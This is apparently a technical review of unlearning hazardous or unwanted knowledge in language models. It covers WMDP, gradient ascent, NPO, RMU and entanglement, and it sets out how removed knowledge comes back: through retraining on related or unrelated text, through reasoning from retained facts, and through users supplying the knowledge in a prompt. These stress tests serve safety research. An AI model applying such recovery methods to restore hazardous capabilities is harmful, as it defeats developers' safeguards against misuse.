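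Patterns of logical inference are closer to general rules. In *Reforming the Mechanism*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited how Qwen-2.5-3B reasons with "if" statements, using patterns such as "if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C." They fine-tuned the model on one example of a pattern, then tested it on examples with different content and on other patterns. Larger training steps made the correction spread better to new examples of the same pattern but did more damage to the other patterns. With ROME, an edit to one landmark can leave another unchanged because their keys differ. A correction to a pattern of inference has to work for any subject, so it can't rely on a key that belongs to one subject.

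Lei and colleagues also estimated which of the model's connections mattered most for each pattern. The more these connections overlapped between two patterns, the more an edit to one changed the model's accuracy on the other. They call this a law, but the evidence is a correlation, and patterns that use similar connections may also be alike in other ways that cause interference. Their next experiment provides better evidence that overlap matters. They trained the model to use more distinct connections for different patterns and more similar ones for examples of the same pattern. Edits made afterwards spread better to new examples and did less damage to other patterns than edits made with the comparison methods.

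## Removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model

Hazardous knowledge mixes arbitrary facts, such as the name of a strain, with general science that doctors and engineers also need. Someone planning mass harm could also rely on a model's skill in combining the two, which includes planning the steps and noticing and fixing problems.

The evidence about storage suggests that rare facts, general science and skills differ in how hard they are to remove. Rare facts should be easy to remove, because few other answers depend on the same directions in weight space. General science should be harder to remove without damage, because it shares weights with knowledge that developers want to keep. Skills should be the hardest to isolate, because a model that can find the fault in a dangerous experiment probably does so in much the same way as it works out why a loaf of bread didn't rise.

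### The WMDP benchmark

Most experiments in this area use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing scores 25%. The first version had 4,157 questions. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives the current number as 3,668, of which 1,273 are about biology, 1,987 about computer security and 408 about chemistry.

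A public list of the most dangerous facts would itself be dangerous, so experts wrote questions about closely related knowledge, such as the components of a cyberweapon or the research that comes before a new virus. Li and colleagues hope that a model without this knowledge will also lack the more dangerous facts. They want the model to keep general knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware.

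A model with a high score on the WMDP benchmark isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The benchmark tests knowledge of specific facts and general science, but it measures little of the skill needed to apply them.

Some of the questions are also harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports 20 such questions in a sample of 128 on computer security, including one that asks which command changes a file's permissions. If a model that originally scored 58% keeps that score on the harmless questions and guesses on the rest, it will score about 30% overall. A model that answers every harmless question correctly and guesses on the rest will score about 37%. A model that scores 25% has therefore probably lost some harmless knowledge too.

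### Gradient ascent and NPO

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by moving each weight in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. It has no built-in stopping point. If a model gives the right answer a probability $p$, training changes the score behind that answer in proportion to $1-p$. In ordinary training these changes shrink as $p$ approaches 1, but gradient ascent lowers $p$, so they grow. The factor $1-p$ rises from 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 to 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. The method therefore makes its largest changes for answers the model has already unlearned, and those changes also affect everything else that uses the same weights. The model quickly loses its general abilities and produces gibberish, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*.

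Their alternative, NPO, adapts a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not. NPO uses only the answers that the model should avoid. Let $r$ be the probability the model now gives to a text in the forget set, divided by the probability it gave originally. The loss is the average over the forget set of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),$$

which amounts to gradient ascent with each text's push multiplied by

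$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier falls to 0.18 when the text is a hundred times less likely than at the start, and to 0.02 when it is ten thousand times less likely. The multiplier therefore weakens the update as the model forgets. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. Earlier methods already struggled to remove 10% of the biographies. NPO, combined with continued training on the retain set, gave reasonable results even for half of them.

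### RMU

Alongside WMDP, Li and colleagues developed a method that works on a model's internal activations instead of its answers. The standard version is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

1. Choose one layer and a random direction for its activations.
2. Feed the model text from the forget set, such as papers on hazardous topics, and train it so that its activations at that layer move towards the random direction.
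3. Feed it text from the retain set as well, and penalize any change in the activations there.
4. Change weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

If $h(x)$ is the layer's activity for a text $x$, $h_0(x)$ its activity in the original model and $u$ the random direction, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h(x)-h_0(x)\|^2,$$

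where $c$ sets how far to push and $\alpha$ how strongly to protect the retain set.

An earlier version, called CUT, compared the model's activations for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic, then pushed activations in the novice direction. A random direction works too, so the method probably succeeds by disrupting the input to later layers, not by giving the model a beginner's knowledge.

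The table shows the accuracy (in percent) of two open models before and after CUT, and of one of them after two older methods. LLMU includes gradient ascent. MMLU is the general knowledge test.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| after LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| after SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
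| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

CUT reduced both models' accuracy on WMDP to near chance and lowered their MMLU scores by 1.5 and 3.9 points. It also reduced accuracy on 122 unpublished, especially sensitive biology questions, which suggests that it blocks a whole topic rather than just a list of facts.

But a low WMDP score is poor evidence that knowledge has left the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects Zephyr-7B's activations while it runs, without changing any weights. Accuracy on the computer security questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. These results are about as good as CUT's, even though everything the model had stored was still there. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations at each layer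 after CUT, and these did only slightly better than guessing. This rules out the possibility that the model computes the answer but doesn't output it, but the weights could still hold knowledge that no longer shows up in the disrupted activations.

### The cost to neighbouring subjects

CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on MMLU only slightly, but accuracy fell sharply on virology and computer security, which are close to the removed topics, even though MMLU's questions on these subjects are introductory. The model did about as well as before on college biology and college computer science. This pattern would be expected if hazardous knowledge shares weights with the ordinary science closest to it.

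Li and colleagues collected harmless biology and computing texts to preserve the model's knowledge of these subjects, but used general encyclopedia articles instead because the method worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Training on harmless biology risked teaching the model what they were trying to remove. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) measured the overlap between the two sets of biology texts at 20.8% for single words and 5.5% for pairs of words. Li and colleagues didn't attempt unlearning for chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

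Even for arbitrary facts, the weight changes that remove one fact can closely resemble those that remove a related one. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that the change that would remove "The capital of France is Paris" had a similarity of 84% to the change that would remove "The capital of Spain is Madrid". One of the many ways to make "Paris" less likely is to damage the model's representation of the word "capital".

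Sondej and Yang's remedy relies on each weight change being an activation multiplied by a gradient. Suppose the activations entering a layer are (10, 1, 0) for the Paris fact and (10, 0, 1) for the Madrid fact. They are 99% similar, but only because they share the first number. If we set that number to zero before calculating the change for Paris, the activation becomes (0, 1, 0), and the change has no effect on the layer's output for Madrid. In practice the common part is spread over many units, so Sondej and Yang find the patterns that vary most across the forget set. They remove 24 of these from the activations and 36 from the gradients, along with the averages.

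The researchers applied this method to WMDP facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and stopped when the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, none of the older methods they tested lowered WMDP accuracy by more than one percentage point. They then allowed the older methods a 3% rise, and still report that their own method's drop in accuracy was more than 30 times as large after an attempt to retrain the model. Their forget set consisted of simple sentences written from the test questions, so the result concerns listed facts more than general science. It suggests that such facts have their own directions, and that older methods damage other knowledge partly because they also change shared directions.

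*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a newer method based on projections and still reports a clear trade-off between lowering WMDP scores and keeping MMLU scores high.

### Frequent facts are harder to remove

Equally arbitrary facts can differ in how hard they are to unlearn. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small language models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies with random details. The biographies of a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others. The researchers then used gradient ascent to stop the models from answering questions about details such as people's employers.

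In the smallest model, question-answering scores fell below 20% for both frequently and rarely mentioned people. But when the researchers had the model continue the beginning of a biography, it scored about 20 points higher on the employers of frequently mentioned people than on those of rarely mentioned people. Larger models retained more of the biographies. Models trained to answer "I don't know" retained almost all of the biographies, scoring at least 98% for both groups.

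Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern with real facts in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They compared frequent and rare facts, including capitals and book authors, whose number of mentions in the training text differed at least a hundredfold. For the same loss of general ability, the model lost more of the rare facts than of the frequent ones.

The prediction that specific facts are easy to remove therefore holds mainly for rare ones. A pathogen strain mentioned in thousands of documents could be as hard to remove as a piece of general science. The curvature results are consistent with this, since the edit that deleted flat directions removed rare facts but preserved common ones.

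Frequency may not be the only difference. In one test from *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), NPO lowered a model's score on questions about names from 51.0% to 1.7%, but the model still scored 31.0% on parents and family and 28.5% on birth and origin. A person's birthplace is about as arbitrary as their name, so arbitrariness can't explain the gap.

Many benchmarks, including TOFU, avoid the problem of frequency by fine-tuning a model on invented facts and then removing them. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that in models that handle both images and text, such facts collapse much faster during unlearning than knowledge from pre-training. It suggests that the invented facts are less connected to the model's other knowledge, but they could also be easier to remove simply because the model learned them last. Either way, success on invented facts probably overstates how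 well a method would remove real hazardous knowledge.

### Entanglement

Researchers call two bodies of knowledge entangled if they share activations, weights or processing steps. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) tested unlearning methods on forget and retain sets whose activations had low, medium or high overlap. Every method did worse when the overlap was high. But the sets contained different examples, which may have differed in ways other than overlap.

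Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data the same and varied the model. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia and varied how much of the training, from none to all, used a technique that gives biology some units of its own. The more they used it, the further apart the models' activations for biology and other subjects were. They then tried to remove biology from each model with three unlearning methods.

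With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the models that stored biology most separately lost only about a quarter as much on the retain set as the most entangled model, for the same amount of forgetting. With the third method, which pushes all the weights away from their original values, the loss was only 1.3 times smaller, a difference within the margin of error. Performance fell more on related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, than on unrelated ones. These results are the best evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, but they aren't quite conclusive, because the training also concentrated biology in particular units, which may have helped by itself.

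In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) used unlearning to remove the world of Harry Potter and, separately, facts about US senators from four language models. They scored each question by how well connected the people and things it mentioned were to the subject's main figures. Before unlearning, the models answered well-connected questions better, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After a method that trains the model to give generic continuations, the correlation was weaker but still positive. After gradient ascent it was negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so the models now tended to do worse on well-connected questions.

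The two results are compatible because they concern different connections. Wybitul and colleagues varied how much the unwanted knowledge shares with what the model should keep. Shah and colleagues measured connections within the unwanted subject, where gradient ascent changes a shared weight once for each fact that uses it. A hazardous topic with many internal links and few external ones could therefore be easy to remove as a whole, though the negative correlations were weak.

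Shah and colleagues also reworded questions to name more of the people and things involved, and recall changed as they expected. For example, after the generic-continuation method, the models got 69% of the reworded questions right, up from 11%. But replacing a pronoun with a name also gives the model a hint, so entanglement may not fully explain the change.

### Removing a skill

Removing facts from a model can easily damage a skill by accident. Krishnan and colleagues tested their smallest model on people whose details they had not tried to remove. Its score for answering questions about these people fell by 25%, but its score for completing their biographies fell by only 10%. The model had apparently lost some of its skill at answering questions along with the targeted facts.

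More capable models show the same problem. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. NPO reduced such a model's accuracy to zero on three tests of difficult mathematics and science, and RMU did less damage, though it was still serious. The usual methods also failed to keep sensitive information out of the written reasoning, even when it no longer appeared in the final answer.

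Removing one skill while keeping the others is harder. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025), researchers tried to make a model lose one language at a time. Adjusting individual neurons worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic this way also significantly harmed at least one other language. A second method, which doesn't treat neurons one by one, mostly avoided this harm. Both methods lowered MMLU scores by less than 5%.

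Some skills can therefore be separated, at least partly, but languages are a favourable case because the words in the input identify the language the model needs. No particular vocabulary marks the skill of planning an experiment or finding a fault. To test fairly whether skills are harder to remove than facts, researchers would have to remove both from the same model with the same methods, and nobody seems to have done this yet.

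### Working out a removed fact again

Even after a fact is perfectly removed from a model, a user may still be able to get it, because the model may infer it from other facts it retains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has lost "Mount Fuji is a volcano" but can work it out if it still knows that the mountain has a crater at the top and that volcanic activity forms craters.

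Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turn this into a definition. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows, $R$ a set of rules for drawing conclusions, and $\Omega(K,R)$ everything that follows from the facts by the rules, including the facts themselves. If an unlearning method aimed at a fact $k$ removes the set of facts $U$, it has deeply unlearned $k$ only if

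$$k \notin \Omega(K\setminus U,\;R).$$

Suppose a model knows ten facts about a family and we want it to forget one of them, that Wyatt is Camila's child. It also knows that Wyatt's mother is Camila, his father is Xavier, and Camila's husband is Xavier. The other six facts are jobs and years of birth. Two rules apply to these facts.

- If someone's mother is Camila, that person is Camila's child.
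- If someone's father is Camila's husband, that person is Camila's child. (This ignores stepchildren.)

Deleting only the target fact is not enough, because it can still be deduced with either rule. Blocking the first rule requires also deleting the fact about Wyatt's mother, and blocking the second requires deleting either the fact about Wyatt's father or the one about Camila's husband. There are therefore two smallest sufficient sets, each containing the target and two other facts.

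Wu and colleagues measure success by recall, the share of a smallest sufficient set that the method removed, using whichever set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model keeps. Suppose a method removes both the target and the fact about Wyatt's mother, but also removes Xavier's job by accident. Its recall is 67%, and its accuracy is 86% because the model keeps six of the seven facts outside the set. But the model can still infer the target from the two facts about Xavier, which only a recall of 100% would prevent.

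In one study, researchers fine-tuned four language models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details of 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing some facts from others. They then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent easily removed the target relationship with little other loss. Deep unlearning, which also removes enough related facts that the target can't be deduced, was harder and could mean removing more than ten facts. Among methods that averaged at least 80% recall (the share of the necessary facts removed), the best accuracy on the facts that should have been kept was 77%, so the model lost nearly a quarter of them.

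The test puts these methods at a disadvantage because they received only the target fact and could remove the supporting facts only through spillover. The method in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) instead traces the target back to the facts that imply it and removes selected ones. That should spare more unrelated knowledge, but it still removes true and possibly useful facts. Hazardous knowledge also has no ready list of rules, like the test's 48, for working out which facts imply others.

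A model may be able to use knowledge that developers removed if a user supplies it in the prompt. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that knows a tiger is a big striped cat. Developers remove the concept of a tiger, but they have to keep "big", "striped" and "cat" because the model needs them to understand other things, such as zebras and ordinary cats. A user then describes a big striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. They call this ununlearning. Their argument applies even to a model that never saw the word "tiger" in training, so better unlearning methods wouldn't solve the problem. They conclude that developers also need to filter what users ask and what models answer.

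Rare, arbitrary facts are easier to remove from a model than hazardous knowledge that follows from general science. Such a fact can't be derived from what the model still knows, so a user would have to find it elsewhere. Knowledge that follows from general science is hard to remove without damaging the model, and it is easy to work out again from what is left.

Models can also put scattered evidence together during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and an unnamed one, "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no training example identified the unnamed city. The model could then often identify City 50337 as Paris and say which country it was in and what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning. Removing every explicit statement of a fact from the training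 data may therefore not prevent a model from learning it.

This ability was unreliable, and the model failed to identify some of the mathematical functions in a similar test. The city task was also easier than discovering something new, because the model had already learned about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it. The model also had about 5,000 distances for each unnamed city, which is probably far more evidence than stray hints about a hazardous fact would provide. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task both attempted, so later models may need less help.

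## Relearning after unlearning

Suppose developers make a language model forget a thousand people's birthdays, and someone then retrains it on a hundred of them. If the model stored each birthday separately, this should restore only those hundred. The data needed for relearning should therefore grow with the number of facts. A rule should take far fewer examples to relearn, since retraining on the past tenses of a few regular verbs may be enough to restore the -ed ending for all the others.

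In many experiments, retraining on some forgotten facts restored others that were not in the retraining data, much as retraining on a few examples of a rule can restore the whole rule. Sometimes even loosely related text was enough. There are two main explanations. The facts may overlap in storage, so that repairing the weights for one partly repairs them for others. Alternatively, unlearning may have left the facts in place and added one change that stops the model from giving any of them. In that case, the model would still contain everything its developers meant to remove, and almost any retraining might reverse the change.

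### Retraining a damaged network on half its words

Psychologists observed this kind of recovery in neural networks long before anyone tried unlearning on a language model. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut corrupted a trained network's weights with noise and found that retraining it on some items also improved its performance on others. In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (1992), Plaut tested whether this effect depends on where the network is damaged.

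The network in this test was like the one Plaut later used for abstract and concrete words, but it only mapped the spellings of 40 short words to their meanings. Its spelling units fed a middle layer, which fed the meaning units, and clean-up units refined the result. Plaut cut some of the connections either from the clean-up units to the meaning units or from the spelling units to the middle layer. In both cases accuracy fell to about 20%. Plaut then retrained the network on only half of the words.

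After damage near the word meanings, the network got over 90% of the practised words right within 20 passes. Its accuracy on the half of the words it didn't practise rose from 20% to 68%. After damage near the spelling input, the practised words took more than 40 passes to reach 90%, and the unpractised words didn't improve. These figures are averages over 20 random lesions in each place.

The recovery is surprising because practising CAT gives no information about what COT means. Plaut proposes that training divides the arbitrary task of linking spellings to meanings into steps, some of which aren't arbitrary. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a weight change that repairs this step for one word tends to repair it for others. Words with similar spellings have unrelated meanings, so each word needs its own corrections near the spelling input. Damage between the middle layer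 and the meaning units gave an intermediate result, with unpractised words improving about a quarter as much as practised ones.

EE, a postal worker with a brain injury from a fall, practised 12 of 24 words such as COUGH and BOUGH with the help of pictures. EE's score rose from 4 to 12 on the practised words and from 1 to 7 on the others. Some other patients improved only on the words they practised. Plaut suggests that the location of the injury could also explain this difference between patients.

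In Plaut's simulation with 100 artificial words, practising words whose meanings were unusual for their category improved the network's performance on untrained words more than practising typical ones did. Practising typical words even made the network worse at untrained words with unusual meanings. Plaut was studying how to choose words for therapy, but the result also suggests that testers who retrain a model only on typical facts could miss some recovery.

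Rules return sooner than rare exceptions, at least in reading. After losing 60% of its hidden units, a copy of the 1996 reading network gets less than 10% right on every kind of word. After about 90 passes of retraining on the full word list, it gets 80% right on regular words, common exceptions and made-up words. It gets only about 45% of rare exceptions right at that point and doesn't reach 88% until pass 600, even though the retraining includes them. Made-up words recover without being in the retraining list because the rule covers them.

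### Recovery or new learning

Performance on items left out of the retraining can also improve because the network learns something from the retraining data that applies to them. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, distinguish this generalization from true recovery, which depends on what the network learned before the damage. One can tell them apart by giving the same retraining to a network that never learned the items, since any improvement there must be generalization.

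Atkins and Murre found that networks with hidden units recovered untrained items even without generalization. The more the networks recovered, the further their weights had moved back towards their old values. Networks without hidden units didn't show this recovery, but later work proved that they can if they have at least as many weights as items.

### How far relearning one item restores another

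Stone and Jupp (2007) gave that proof in *Free-Lunch Learning*, their name for the recovery of untrained items. The effect also occurs in people. In an earlier experiment, people learned a scrambled keyboard layout and partly forgot it, and relearning some of the letters improved their memory for the rest.

The proof concerns a linear network, whose output is the weighted sum of its inputs, $w\cdot x$. Suppose the weights $w_0$ give the right output for every item, and forgetting adds a random drift $v$ that is equally likely to point in any direction. The output for item 1 is then off by $x_1\cdot v$. Relearning item 2 takes the weights to the nearest point where item 2 is right again, which means subtracting $(x_2\cdot v)\,x_2$. If both inputs have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$, the output for item 1 is now off by $x_1\cdot v-(x_2\cdot v)\cos\theta$. Squaring these errors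 and averaging over all directions of drift gives

$$\frac{\text{error on item 1 after relearning item 2}}{\text{error on item 1 before}}=1-\cos^2\theta.$$

Relearning item 2 therefore removes, on average, a share $\cos^2\theta$ of the error on item 1. The share is 100% if the inputs are identical, 25% if the angle between them is 60°, and zero if they are at a right angle.

Two example drifts show where the quarter comes from. Suppose the inputs for items 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which are 60° apart. A drift of (1, 0) puts item 1 off by 1 and item 2 off by 0.5. Correcting item 2 reduces item 1's squared error from 1 to 0.56. A drift of (0, 1) leaves item 1 right and puts item 2 off by 0.87. Correcting item 2 then raises item 1's squared error from 0 to 0.19. Item 1's total squared error over the two cases falls from 1 to 0.75. Relearning can make another item worse, but in networks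 with many weights and many items, the untrained items as a group almost always improve.

The formula does not include the correct answers, so relearning one item can help recover another even if nobody could work out one from the other, provided that their inputs overlap. Stone and Jupp give the extreme example that relearning to ride a unicycle could improve your French.

Two random inputs to a network with $n$ weights are nearly at right angles, and if $\theta$ is the angle between them, $\cos^2\theta$ averages only $1/n$. Relearning one item therefore removes little of the error on another, but the effects add up, and relearning $m$ items removes about $m/n$ of the error on each of the others. Relearning 90 out of 100 items removes 90% of the error on the other 10 in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in a network with 1,000. Stone and Jupp use this to argue that brains benefit from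 pruning unused connections. The same arithmetic implies, though they don't discuss it, that a network filled close to its capacity should be more prone to recovering items it wasn't retrained on than one with room to spare.

The way a network forgets can reverse the result. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, prove that if forgetting shrinks all the weights towards zero, relearning some items makes the network worse on the rest, on average. If the same two inputs have correct answers of 1 or −1, chosen at random, halving the weights halves both outputs, so item 1 has a squared error of 0.25. Correcting item 2 moves item 1's output by 0.25, towards its correct answer if the two answers agree and away from it if they differ. Item 1's squared error becomes 0.06 or 0.56, an average of 0.31, which is a quarter higher than before. After random drift, similar inputs tend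 to be wrong in the same direction, so correcting one also helps the other. After shrinkage, the direction of each error depends on the item's own answer, and arbitrary answers often differ. If similar inputs had similar answers, as they do under a rule, relearning would help after shrinkage too. Neither paper draws that conclusion, but it follows from the same arithmetic.

Unlike drift or shrinkage, unlearning deliberately pushes a model away from the right answers. Neither paper analyzes this case, but the two-item network gives a rough idea. Suppose unlearning changes the weights along each item's own input, by the same amount for both items, so that each output moves away from its correct answer. Relearning one item then removes, on average, 55% of the error on the other, more than twice as much as after random drift. This is because some of the push against each item also affected the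 other, and relearning undoes that part.

The damage that unlearning does to facts it should leave alone also depends on overlap. In a similar linear analysis, *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) finds that performance on an input drops more when the input has a larger component along the directions of the deleted examples. Fine-tuning on the retain set doesn't fully repair this damage.

### Independent facts in a language model

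Language models hold far more facts than these networks, and nobody can calculate the angles between all of them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, instead chose facts that can't be guessed from one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man was released.

The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with multiple-choice questions on four sets of facts. Three covered knowledge from pre-training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from different areas of the MMLU test, and WMDP questions, excluding near-duplicates and questions about skills. For the fourth, they fine-tuned the model on a list of invented people with random birth years. They applied unlearning to a whole set, retrained the model on four fifths of it (628 facts), and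 tested it on the remaining 157.

The researchers tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. They compared each unlearned model with the original model after the same retraining. For all three methods and all three sets of pre-training facts, the unlearned model regained at least 88% of the original's accuracy. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because accuracy includes lucky guesses. If the original got 60% of four-option questions right, the unlearned model would get about 53%, which is four fifths of the original's accuracy above chance. Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining restored the years.

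By contrast, retraining recovered hardly any of the unlearned birthdays. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, retraining on four fifths of the birthdays regained less than 35% of the original accuracy on the rest. Even a model that had never learned any of the birthdays got up to 31.2% right after the same retraining. The poor recovery would make sense if the model stored each birthday separately, but the years of historical events are also close to arbitrary, and retraining did recover those. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so that unlearning can easily reverse it.

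After RMU, however, many of the birthdays did return. The model had stored them in the same way before unlearning, so the difference must come from what each method did to the model. RMU pushes the activations for every text in the forget set towards one random direction. This is close to suppressing all the birthdays with a single change, so retraining on any of them should weaken the suppression for all of them. Deeb and Roger don't make this argument, but it fits their results better than overlapping storage does.

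The birthday result was also sensitive to a small flaw in the data. In an early version of the list, a few names appeared twice with different dates, and retraining on some of the birthdays after unlearning did recover the others. The result changed when a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to replace the duplicates.

They also checked whether their test can detect facts when unlearning hides them for only some people. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to unlearn some people's birthdays and keep others', so the facts were still in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays brought accuracy on the rest of them back to 83%. The test therefore works even when the hiding is selective, although it could still fail if each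 fact were hidden in a different part of the network.

### Which text brings facts back

Retraining can restore forgotten facts even when the retraining data contains none of them. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made a model forget everything it had learned about Harry Potter from a set of novels and fan discussions. After retraining on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger, the model could again supply her name. In another test, a model that had unlearned a passage from one of the novels reproduced much more of it after training on general facts about the main characters. Longer unlearning made recovery harder.

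To find out what makes recovery likely, the researchers trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared between one and seven times. After unlearning, the model never gave "Mark" after "Anthony". They then retrained it on the lists, cut off after "Anthony". The table shows how often the model added "Mark" to new lists ending in "Anthony" after 17 retraining steps.

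| Times the pair appeared | "Mark" returned |
|---|---|
| 7 | 100% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on how strongly the retraining data correlate with the forgotten item. But repetition also gives the model more practice on the pair of names, and frequent facts are harder to unlearn anyway. When the pair appeared only once, the model may never have linked the names outside that list, so the 0% doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning removed the link.

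Lists of women's names also restored the pair in 20% of cases, and gibberish did so in 9%. Neither contains anything about Anthony or Mark, so overlap between facts is unlikely to explain these cases.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the retraining text matters more than its topic. They made a model forget ten of the invented authors in TOFU and tested whether it could still answer questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, whom the model had not been made to forget.

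Questions about different authors restored far more of the forgotten names than those about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though many contained the names the model had to produce. Questions in the same form about other people restored names within a few steps.

The answers came back partly because unlearning had mostly taught the model not to begin them. An answer in TOFU consists of a stock phrase ("The full name of the author is") and a name, and as unlearning went on, the model's loss rose more on the stock phrase than on the name. Training on other authors restored the phrase, and the model then produced the name as well.

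When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the loss rose about equally on phrases and names. After 50 steps of this unlearning, the same retraining restored no names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, scoring 0.31 on the retain set instead of 0.16. This is good evidence that much of the recovery had been caused by a suppressed form of answer shared by all the facts.

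Earlier evidence that topic matters in relearning may have come from unequal amounts of training. In the BLUR benchmark, closely related text restored the most unlearned knowledge, but the sets of related text were also larger, so models trained on them for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps, most of the difference disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

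Retraining on loosely related text doesn't always restore unlearned knowledge. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), one pass of retraining on indirect text restored little of the unlearned TOFU material, and a mixture of the forget and retain sets restored the most. That mixture includes the forgotten answers, so some of its effect is new learning.

### A single change that hides many facts

Models can also lose access to facts without being trained to forget them. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

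At that point, training the model for one pass on questions about half of the original people restored its accuracy on the other half to nearly 100%. Doing the same at the end of the new training restored it to 96%. The people's details were unrelated, so the model could not have learned about the second half from the first and must have kept those details. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it had lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question.

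In a related result, a chat model that no longer refused any harmful requests was trained on ten refusals, and it then refused about 99% of such requests. Refusal applies to countless requests, so it resembles a rule, and as predicted, a few examples were enough to restore it.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain such losses with a small network that stores facts as links from keys to answers. Each key has a part that all facts share and a part of its own:

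$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is the shared part, $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. When the network is trained on new facts whose answers all come from one half of the vocabulary, each new fact pushes it towards that half. Because all keys contain $\mu$, the push also moves the internal states of the old facts, all in the same direction and at a speed proportional to $\alpha$. The network then gets old facts wrong if their answers are in the other half, because it favours answers from the new facts' half. But the states of these old facts have hardly moved relative to one another, and for most of them the network still ranks the correct answer first within its own half of the vocabulary.

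In this network, the old facts return even without retraining on them. The network rescales its internal states to a fixed size, so a large shared shift shrinks the parts that distinguish one fact from another. Telling the new facts apart eventually requires those parts, so training on the new facts then reverses the shift. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact build up, and the network slowly and permanently loses that fact.

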